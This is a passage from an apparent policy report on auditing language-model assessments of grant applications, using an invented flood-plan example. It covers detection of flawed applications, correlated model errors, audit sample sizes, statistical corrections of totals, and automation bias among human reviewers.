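| Mismatch with the call | The call has different aims | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | Inflated budget, missing justification | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | Too little time for the tasks | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | Irrelevant partners | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Team | Key people missing | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | Vague methods, unexplained abbreviations | 1% | 15% | 2% |

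These are the shares of reviews that clearly identified the flaw. With half credit for partial answers, the overall detection rate was 21.2%. The model never flagged an unexplained abbreviation, probably because it could infer the meaning from context. Human reviewers had complained about unexplained abbreviations in the original applications.

The model did best at detecting mismatches with the call, but this result is also the least certain. Thorne and colleagues created these mismatches by changing the funder's call documents rather than the applications. They suspect that the model had seen similar calls in training and detected departures from the usual pattern. It might be worse at detecting an application that strays from an ordinary call.

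The test used one small model and six applications from one computer science department. It did not measure how many of the flaws human reviewers catch, and they would surely miss some too. A stronger model would probably catch more. The model's uneven detection across types of flaw matters more than its average detection rate, because a reviewer who reads a sensible comment about the budget may assume that the model also checked the team. The hypothetical ministry could remove the evacuation maps from 20 good plans and the cost estimates from 20 others to see which gaps its model misses. This would show when the model passes flawed plans, which a review of only the plans it failed could not.

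Pairs show only the effects of features that someone thought to vary. Random variation can also look like an effect. When Thorne and colleagues had the model score the same application repeatedly, noise accounted for most of the variation in scores for whole applications, and about half when the model scored sections separately. The ministry therefore has to score each version several times.

### Repeated runs with reworded prompts

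If a plan fails under one wording of a criterion and passes under another with the same meaning, the criterion is probably too vague. The ministry can score the same plans with several wordings and count the changed results in each group. If rewording the staffing criterion mostly changes results for small municipalities, the ministry can check their staffing scores first.

Reviewers first need to know how much the results change when the wording stays the same. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI models graded the homework of 23 students five times. Roughly half the students would have received different totals from one run to another.

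No particular wording seems safe. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of scoring prompts, including their length and the role they assign to the model, and found none that consistently raised agreement between models. How the software uses the rubric may matter more. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), rewording or reordering the rubric had less effect when the software first turned it into a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards.

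A more drastic test is to reverse the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote a criterion for each of 1,000 health conversations to require the opposite. The judging model should have reversed its verdict, but it kept the original one in 83% of cases for answers from one chatbot and 68% for answers from another. If a model still gives volunteer-run plans a failing grade after the rubric states a preference for volunteers, it is not applying the rubric.

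This method misses errors that appear under every wording. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 Portuguese and English essays several times each. Averaging the repeated scores made them more stable but did not bring them into line with human scores, because each model remained too strict or too lenient in its own way.

### Comparing several models

Comparing a second model's assessments with the first's may reveal errors, but only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each wrongly fail 25% of the 280 adequate plans from small municipalities. If their errors were unrelated, all three would fail the same plan only about four times, and their disagreements would point to the other errors. If all three misread "sufficient staff" in the same way, they would fail the same 70 plans and never disagree, so a ministry that reviewed only disagreements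 would find none of these errors.

Real models are somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. They count a model with a particular style of prompt as one judge, and calculate how many independent judges a group of n judges is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Five small models, each used with two styles of prompt, made up ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

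Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, having the same developer made almost no difference. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small ones was only 0.07. A weaker model could therefore provide useful warnings, although it would also raise more false alarms.

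The same problem appears when models apply rubrics. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with Jev, software that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, whereas unrelated errors would have produced about 50% agreement. Some of these answers may not be true errors, since the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric did not mention.

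A majority vote does not remove errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which combining two models with opposite biases improved the results. But a ministry can choose such a pair only after measuring each model's bias against expert judgements.

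### Patterns in overrides and appeals

Reviewers who correct the model also produce evidence of repeated errors, without any extra reviews, if they record which criterion they changed and why. If experts read all 666 failed plans and catch every error, they will override the model on 39% of the failed plans from small municipalities (70 of 178) and 11% of those from large ones (56 of 488). No single reviewer would notice this difference, but the ministry would see it after combining their records. The written reasons could also reveal a group nobody had thought of, such as plans that rely on a regional authority.

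Overrides reveal only the errors that reviewers notice in the cases they see, so they will not reveal the 60 wrongly passed plans. If the model's reasons are especially convincing in cases from small municipalities, reviewers will correct fewer of the errors in those cases, and the gap will appear smaller than it is.

Appeals can be even more misleading. Suppose nobody reviews the failed plans, and 40% of the wrongly failed large municipalities appeal but only 10% of the small ones, which have no lawyers. If every appeal succeeds, the ministry will correct about 22 errors for large municipalities and seven for small ones, and might conclude that the model is biased against large municipalities. Appeals are useful for finding out what went wrong in a case, but a low number of appeals from a group is not evidence that the group is being assessed accurately.

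### Shifts in the distribution of scores

The ministry can also monitor the model's scores without any expert judgements. In the invented example, the model fails 44.5% of the plans from small municipalities and 30.5% of those from large ones. That gap is a reason to investigate but does not prove an error, because small municipalities might write worse plans.

A sudden change over time is easier to investigate. If the failure rate rises in July, either the plans or the model may have changed. The ministry can check by rescoring a fixed set of old plans at regular intervals. Since these plans don't change, a lasting shift in their scores beyond the usual variation must come from the model or the software around it.

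Sunkavalli tested this on five changes of model version. The largest drop was 133 points on a scale of 1,000, while another change raised scores by 125. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes reliably. Detecting the smallest, a drop of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Shifts of this size matter when the threshold is fixed. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest models wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays, judged by the human scores.

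The average score alone can miss changes in individual results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared two versions of a Mistral model on research proposals. Scores became slightly more lenient on average, but 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Because 93% of the scores were identical, much of that selection was probably arbitrary to begin with. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports a similar result from a very small test. After an update, Google's Gemini classified the same number of 12 mathematics tasks correctly, but not the same tasks. The ministry should therefore compare the results plan by plan.

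The fixed set must also include enough plans from small municipalities, or a change that affects only them will go unnoticed. If the model has misread "sufficient staff" from the beginning, its scores will not shift, and the ministry will find the error only by comparing the scores with expert judgements or by testing the wording directly.

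## How many cases must experts check, and what can the results correct?

Expert judgements take time, so a ministry that wants to compare them with the model's scores has to decide how many plans to audit. A fixed percentage, such as one plan in ten, is simple to administer but yields too few cases in a small programme and more than necessary in a large one. If experts check n randomly drawn cases and find errors in a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is about

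1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The total number of cases does not appear in this formula. In the invented example, the model misjudges 186 of the 2,000 flood plans, or 9.3%. A random sample of 200 plans would estimate this share to within about 4 percentage points. With 200,000 plans and the same error rate, a sample of 200 would give about the same margin, although it would be only 0.1% of the total. In a programme with 50 plans, checking one in ten would mean checking five, which is too few for a useful estimate.

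The total number of cases affects the required sample size only when the sample is a large share of that total. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), which audited an AI agent's labels for software changes, uses a common formula that accounts for this. For a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points, the formula requires checking 323 cases out of 2,000, 377 out of 20,000, and never more than 385, however large the total.

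The US food-assistance programme, SNAP, also limits its samples in this way. State reviewers check a sample of cases, and federal reviewers then recheck part of that sample. One of the two schedules in eCFR's *Federal monitoring*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the minimum for this second check at 150 cases in a state with a monthly caseload of 10,000 or less. The minimum rises to 400 at a caseload of 60,000 and does not increase beyond that.

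How the ministry selects plans for checking matters as much as how many it selects. If reviewers pick plans that look doubtful, they will find more errors, but the error rate among those plans will not apply to the rest. In the software study, the auditors checked 293 random records and all 35 records that the agent had labelled with low confidence, but they calculated the error rate from the random records alone. The ministry can likewise investigate suspicious plans as long as it leaves them out of the estimate.

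### When experts find no errors

Suppose experts check n random plans and find nothing wrong. The true error rate p may still be above zero. The chance that one random plan is free of error is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the ministry can rule out any error rate that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

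(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If experts find no errors in a sample of 300 plans, the result therefore supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. With a sample of 100, the limit is 3%. Even at 1%, as many as 20 of the 2,000 plans could be misjudged.

The same equation gives the number of plans experts must check to be likely to find a rare error at least once. If an error affects 2% of plans, the chance of missing it in n plans is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n is greater than ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, so experts must check 149 plans. (About 143 would be enough because the ministry draws them from only 2,000.) On average, though, only three of the 149 plans would contain the error, which may be too few to reveal a pattern.

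Drug-safety researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. A clean random sample of 300 plans is therefore less reassuring for small municipalities. Only about 60 of the plans are theirs, so the upper limit for this group is 3/60, or 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before relying on a result of zero. The same question applies to experts checking plans, who may also report a clean sample because they skimmed and missed errors.

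### Sampling by group

A random sample of 100 plans would include about 14 adequate plans from small municipalities and about 56 from large ones. The model would wrongly fail three or four of the adequate plans from small municipalities (25%) and about three of those from large ones (5%), but chance could easily explain such a difference in so small a sample.

If the ministry instead draws 100 plans from each group, it can expect about 17.5 wrongly failed plans among 70 adequate ones from small municipalities, and 3.5 among 70 from large ones. Part of the improvement comes from checking 200 plans instead of 100, but equal groups also help. With them, the estimate of the 20-point difference has a margin of about 11 points, compared with about 17 for 200 plans drawn without regard to size.

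The ministry must then weight the groups by their share of plans when it calculates an overall rate. Without weights, the equal samples give a rate of 15%, or 21 of 140 adequate plans wrongly failed by the model. Small municipalities submit only a fifth of the plans, so the correct rate is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%.

Each group sampled separately takes more expert time. Checking 100 plans from each of ten regions would take 1,000 judgements, half as many as checking every plan. The ministry should sample a group separately only where it has reason to expect different errors, or where an error would do the most harm.

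### Why the audit must include passed plans

An audit of the failed plans alone would miss the 60 inadequate plans that passed. Experts also couldn't use it to calculate the model's sensitivity or specificity, because both depend on plans that passed as well as plans that failed. If the ministry counted only the 540 inadequate plans that failed, it would report that 27% of all plans are inadequate, when the true figure is 30%.

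Wrong passes are harder to find because they make up only 4.5% of the passed plans. Experts need to check 66 passed plans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they checked 200, they would find about nine, and the ministry could estimate the total number of wrong passes at 60, give or take 38. If experts already judge every failed plan without seeing the model's result, the ministry can use the whole audit to check passed plans.

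SNAP samples active cases separately from negative ones, which are households that a state has refused, suspended or removed, according to the eCFR. But CBPP, an American policy research organisation, points out that wrongly refusing an eligible family does not count towards a state's payment error rate. A state can therefore improve its official figure by refusing doubtful applications. According to USDA, which runs SNAP, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits, in most cases from October 2027. This strengthens the incentive to refuse. Similarly, a ministry that reported only wrongly passed plans would give its staff an incentive to fail doubtful ones.

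### How a sample corrects a total

Suppose the ministry wants to send engineers to every small municipality with an inadequate plan and needs to know how many municipalities to budget for. The model rates 178 of the 400 plans (44.5%) as inadequate. In our invented figures, only 120 (30%) actually are, but the ministry would have to estimate that number from an audit.

One method starts from how the model's total comes about. If θ is the true share of inadequate plans, the model fails some plans rightly and others wrongly:

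share failed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (share failed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For small municipalities, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.75, so the formula gives (0.445 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.195 / 0.65 = 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models.

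Another method corrects the model's failure rate without using sensitivity or specificity. In a typical sample of 100 plans from small municipalities, the model fails 44.5% of the plans and the experts fail 30%, a gap of 14.5 points. Subtracting that gap from the model's 44.5% for all 400 plans again gives 30%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for many kinds of estimates in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They note that survey statisticians already knew the version for a simple average as the difference estimator. The method requires a random sample but no assumption about how good the model is.

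The model's assessments are useful because samples are rarely as typical as this one, where the experts' own 30% was already right. Suppose that, by chance, 35 of the 100 plans are inadequate. The experts alone would put the share at 35%. The model would fail about 48 of these plans, more than its usual 44.5%, which suggests that the sample is weaker than average. Subtracting the gap of about 13 points between the model and the experts from 44.5% gives a corrected estimate of about 32%, closer to the true 30%.

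A refined version adjusts how much weight the model's results get:

estimate = E + b × (M − m)

Here E is the share of sampled plans that the experts fail, m is the share of sampled plans that the model fails, and M is the share of all plans that the model fails. Setting b to 1 gives the average-gap method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's results. The best value of b depends on how closely the model's results follow the experts'. eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance* sets out a formula of the same form for SNAP, with state reviewers in place of the model and federal reviewers in place of the experts.

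The methods differ in precision. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the estimated share of inadequate plans when experts audit 100 plans from each group. The margins are based on variance formulas in Lee and colleagues' paper and in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They would be somewhat smaller if they accounted for the limited total number of plans.

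| Invented example: margin in percentage points | Small municipalities | Large municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' results alone | ±9.0 | ±9.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±12.0 | ±5.7 |
| Average gap | ±8.4 | ±5.0 |
| Average gap, best weight | ±7.2 | ±4.8 |

For large municipalities, where the model makes few mistakes, it nearly halves the margin. For small ones it helps much less, and the Rogan–Gladen formula is less precise than ignoring the model. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with real models. They tested seven on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on the same number of human judgements used alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the average-gap method is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

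Using the model's uncorrected total is riskier still. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that even 100 human labels, used alone, avoided false findings better than language-model labels did.

### A correction in the Californian justice system

Californian prosecutors must base their initial charging decision on a police report that omits names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race. Many offices remove these details with bc2, software that uses GPT-4.1. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026), co-written by developers of bc2, used GPT-5.5 to search 1,067 processed reports for details that bc2 had missed. The two models might miss the same details, so the researchers had people judge a small random sample, drawn by group, and used those judgments to correct GPT-5.5's findings.

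An estimated 3.3% of the reports still contained something the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove. In 2025, the offices themselves had reported incomplete removal in only 0.7% of reports. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different reports and GPT-5.5 counted some borderline cases as errors. Still, a prosecutor reading a report to decide on a charge is likely to flag fewer missed removals than someone searching for them.

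### Error rates from the wrong group

The Rogan–Gladen correction can make a total less accurate if the ministry uses one set of error rates for everyone. The model's overall specificity is 0.91. If the ministry uses this figure for both groups, the corrected share of inadequate plans is 44% for small municipalities and 27% for large ones, although the true share is 30% in both. The correction therefore widens the false difference between the groups from 14 points to 17.

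*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real data. Mistral Large judged whether two other language models had answered biology questions correctly. One model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but Mistral Large's raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased this false deficit to 33 points. Mistral Large was much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's, and the shared rates did not reflect this difference.

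How much such a mistake affects the estimate depends on the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. For small municipalities the denominator is 0.65, so a one-point error in the numerator becomes about 1.5 points in the estimate. If the denominator were 0.10, the same error would become 10 points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the denominator for each group, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when it is low. Correcting each group separately can also improve precision. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) shows how to do this when a model's errors differ between groups.

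None of these methods corrects the experts' own errors, which carry over into the corrected total.

### When to sample again

An audit sample describes the plans and the model at the time the ministry drew it. Suppose that, after a year of training courses, only 15% of small municipalities' plans are inadequate instead of 30%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model now rates about 35% inadequate. Subtracting last year's gap of 14.5 points from that figure gives about 20%, which is too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula with last year's error rates gives the correct 15%, because it does not require the share of inadequate plans to stay the same.

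National statistical offices face this problem when they use software to classify households or companies every month. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) examines another correction, which assumes that the share of errors among the failed cases and among the passed cases stays constant. When the true share of cases that should fail changes, this correction produces an error that a larger original sample does not remove. The Rogan–Gladen formula works better over short periods if the model's sensitivity and specificity are stable.

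They will not be stable if the supplier replaces the model, the ministry changes the prompt or the rubric, or municipalities learn to tailor their writing to the software. The ministry should draw a new sample after any of these changes, and also at regular intervals, since it may not notice that municipalities have changed how they write. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends spreading an audit sample over the whole period the documents cover, so that it does not reflect only one year's habits.

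The ministry also needs a new sample after correcting an error that the audit found. Walia and colleagues improved bc2's instructions after finding errors such as missed abbreviations like "W/F" for a white woman. The share of reports with missed details, this time including locations, fell from 30.0% to 6.7%. The researchers acknowledge that 6.7% may be too low, because they measured it on the same reports they had used to find the errors.

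If plans arrive throughout the year, officials may want to look at the audit results every month and stop auditing once the results seem good enough. An ordinary 95% interval is not designed for this, because each extra look adds another chance of a misleading result. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes an interval that remains valid however often officials look. In simulations it held even when the models' judgements were strongly biased, because its validity depends on the random human checks, and a more accurate model only reduces the number of checks needed.

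### A correct total can hide many wrong decisions

At the corrected rate of 30%, the ministry should budget for 120 small municipalities instead of 178, but the rate does not show which 120. The model wrongly failed 70 plans and wrongly passed 12, so it misjudged 82. Its count of failed plans is only 58 too high because the 12 wrong passes offset 12 of the wrong failures.

Among large municipalities, the model's errors almost cancel out. It fails 488 plans and 480 are actually inadequate, so its total needs hardly any correction, even though it wrongly fails 56 plans and wrongly passes 48. Meertens and colleagues stress the opposite danger, that software can classify most individual cases correctly and still produce badly biased totals. The ministry therefore needs to measure both the error in the total and the errors in individual cases.

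Adjusting the total can't correct the individual decisions. Passing the 58 failed plans with the highest scores would make the number of failures among small municipalities right, but some of those plans might be inadequate, and at least 12 adequate ones would still fail. The Californian estimate has the same limit. If 3.3% applied to the 119,030 cases in which prosecutors used bc2 in 2025, prosecutors would have seen details that the law forbids in about 3,900 of them, but the estimate could not identify the defendants in those cases.

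For individual municipalities, the audit is useful mainly for showing where experts should look. The 100 audited plans from small municipalities would include 17 or 18 that were wrongly failed, which the ministry can correct at once. About 52 of the roughly 130 failed plans that no expert had read would also have been wrongly failed. With an error rate this high, the ministry should have experts read all of those unread plans before it refuses any of these municipalities a grant.

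## Do reviewers correct the model or follow it?

Expert review of every failed plan helps municipalities only if the experts catch and correct the model's mistakes. In the invented example, the model wrongly failed 126 of the 2,000 flood plans. If reviewers read all 666 failed plans and correct 60% of these errors, or about 76, then about 50 municipalities will still lose their eligibility, and their files will record that a person checked the result.

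Reviewing the failed plans would still be worthwhile, because it would cut the share that deserved to pass from 19% to 8.5% (50 of the remaining 590). At €500 per review, correcting each error would cost about €4,400 and prevent €10,000 of damage. The reviews would cost more than they save only if reviewers caught fewer than about 26% of the errors. The case for reviewing passed plans is weaker. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, a wrong pass has to do about €18,500 of damage to justify the reviews, compared with €11,100 if they catch every error.

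The 60% is an assumption. The real figure depends on the reviewers, the task and how the software presents the score. Experiments give some idea of how each affects it.

### Marks that are too harsh

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a mark that is obviously wrong. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, where the fair mark was 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, where the fair mark was 2. Each teacher was told, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and then gave the exercise a new mark.

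A teacher who simply kept the 5 would be three points from the fair mark. The table gives the average distance that remained.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Suggested mark too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no clear difference, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of both cases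 together, the label's effect did depend on whether the mark was too harsh or too generous.

These teachers gave an AI's harsh mark more credit than a colleague's. This matters for refusals, because a reviewer who checks failed plans is looking for marks that are too harsh. Teachers corrected less of the error in generous marks than in harsh ones, whichever label they saw, perhaps because they hesitated to give a student 2 out of 10.

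Correcting part of an error may also change nothing when the result depends on a threshold. Suppose a municipality's flood plan needs 60 points to pass and deserves 66, but the model gives it 50. A reviewer who corrects half of the error will give it 58, and the plan will still fail.

Every group in the experiment saw a suggested score before marking the exercise, so the experiment measures the effect of the AI label but not the whole effect of seeing a score first. The right answer was also easy to find. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make real reviewers rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

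The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain, so they are a poor basis for choosing reviewers. They also don't support the idea that people who know technology well make safer reviewers. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the AI's perceived ability. This explanation is less secure, because on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and they gave these ratings only after marking the exercise.

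### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may also follow the model only when its result confirms what the reviewer already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, call this selective adherence. They tested for both selective adherence and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that other evidence contradicted and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

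Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 citizens and the third with 1,345 civil servants. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it does not show that participants weighed the contradicting evidence properly. The result would have been the same if they had followed both kinds of advice too readily.

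The second experiment also varied the ethnic background of the person whose case participants were judging. Participants followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype about that person's group. This bias was about as strong when the advice came from an algorithm as when it came from an expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern among the civil servants in the third experiment. While they were preparing it, a scandal broke over the Dutch tax authorities' use of an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from ordinary citizens in training and experience. The experiment also can't show whether officials would remain as alert after the scandal faded.

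Selective adherence could make a model's errors much more unequal between groups. The invented model wrongly fails 25% of the adequate plans from small municipalities and 5% of those from large ones. Suppose reviewers assume that small municipalities are badly organised, and therefore catch only 40% of the wrong failures there but 80% of those in large municipalities. After the review, 42 of the 280 adequate plans from small municipalities (15%) still fail, compared with about 11 of the 1,120 from large ones (1%). The reviewers have corrected more than half of the wrong failures, but an adequate plan from a small municipality has gone from being five times as likely to fail as one from a large municipality to 15 times as likely.

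Some evidence comes from criminal justice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave participants pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

Judges seem harder to sway. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such scores in court, finds no sign that judges use them as a shortcut. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect. But judges usually hear from two sides before they decide, while a reviewer of failed flood plans sees only the plan and the model's assessment, so these findings may not apply there.

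Experienced professionals can be misled too. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers, in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. It also describes an experiment in which a manipulated listing price swayed estate agents as much as students, though most of the agents denied being influenced and the students admitted it. A ministry therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether the model influences them.

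The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. This fits the mixed results, and it means a ministry has to measure the bias among its own reviewers.

### Correct results that reviewers overturn

Reviewers can also do harm by changing correct results. The invented model rightly failed 540 plans. If reviewers overturn 5% of those decisions, another 27 inadequate plans pass. The review still removes more errors than it adds, because the same reviewers correct 76 wrong failures.

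With a better model, reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose the model still rightly fails 540 plans but wrongly fails only 20. Reviewers with the same habits would correct 12 errors and introduce 27, because they would have far fewer errors to find but just as many correct results to overturn.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve accuracy when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and newer models beat people at more tasks, so adding a human reviewer may now reduce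 accuracy more often.

A more recent explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, MIT researchers found that an assistant can lower a person's accuracy if the person does not realise that it is repeating something they already know. Suppose a reviewer lowers a plan's mark slightly because its evacuation chapter is short. If the reviewer then sees a low model score and lowers the mark again, the short chapter may have counted twice.

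False alarms can also make people distrust a tool that is usually right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, the opposite of over-reliance. Some of the Portuguese staff who checked applications for energy-saving home improvements lost confidence in their software this way.

*Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit by MIT Solve, an American programme that runs competitions for social projects. The audit covered 80 applications that MIT Solve's AI tool had passed or failed. People agreed with the tool on 70. Of the other ten, the tool had passed eight that people failed and failed two that people passed. When reviewers looked again at those two, they found that the tool had been wrong about one and the people about the other. Two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why a ministry shouldn't count every override as a correction.

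Overriding the model may also be unpleasant. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received a computer recommendation that disagreed with their own judgement. Those who thought the recommendation came from an AI became less confident, especially if they rejected it. A reviewer who overrides the model several times a day may therefore become less willing to do so, even when overriding is right.

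### Judging the plan before seeing the score

Reviewers who judge a plan before seeing the model's result can compare that result with their own judgment. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before they saw its recommendation.

A newer paper, *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, tests this remedy in a simulated welfare office, with four open-source language models instead of people reviewing an algorithm's recommendations. The models made 16,070 decisions. In routine cases, the share of errors they corrected was 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points lower, depending on the model, when they saw the recommendation before forming a provisional view.

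The simulation also suggests how a good algorithm can weaken review. When the algorithm became more accurate on routine cases, reviewers relied on it more in unusual cases too, but only if they saw its advice first. Reviewers also shifted their attention between cases, but this did not reliably improve decisions about applicants with missing documents or income from gig work.

The paper stresses that these figures are not estimates of how officials would behave. Unlike an official, a language model doesn't get tired or worry about its manager's opinion. The simulation is useful for working out what to test on people, and its results point in the same direction as the earlier research, but it is not a basis for predicting how many more of the 126 wrongly failed plans a ministry would restore.

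The model saves little time when reviewers judge first, because they still have to read the plan properly. Judging first also fails if reviewers drop their own judgement as soon as they see the score. The ministry should therefore save the first judgement and record any later change. If reviewers often move from "adequate" to the model's "inadequate" but rarely persist in a disagreement, judging first has achieved little.

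A quicker version would have reviewers judge only the criterion that decided the result. If a plan failed on staffing, the reviewer would read and mark the staffing chapter before seeing the model's mark. But reviewers would soon guess that the ministry shows them only chapters the model marked down. The ministry could prevent this by mixing in some chapters the model rated well.

### Showing the model's reasons

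Written reasons can make a wrong result more convincing to reviewers. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a test of this by MIT Solve and researchers from Harvard and the University of Washington. In the test, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for a health equity competition, using a rubric to decide whether each should go on to the next stage. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, and with both a recommendation and written reasons.

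In this early account of the experiment, screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without. Giving reasons with the AI's recommendation made no difference on factual criteria, but it made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation on criteria that called for opinion. Experts were affected as much as the community screeners.

The researchers have since revised their analysis of whether the decisions improved. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the latest version's conclusion that recommendations improved decisions only when given without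 reasons. The reasons made screeners especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, including when the expert panel would have let the proposal through.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version by the consultancy Okoone, reports that screeners who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without reasons. Screeners who had not seen it reached the same result 54% of the time. The 21-point difference shows how strongly the recommendation influenced people, but not all of this influence was harmful, since recommendations without reasons improved their decisions. If agreement was about the same with and without reasons, the reasons must mainly have changed which recommendations people followed.

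The experiment used the judgement of four experts as its benchmark, and they could be wrong about an early-stage idea. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would also write better reasons for the ones it still made.

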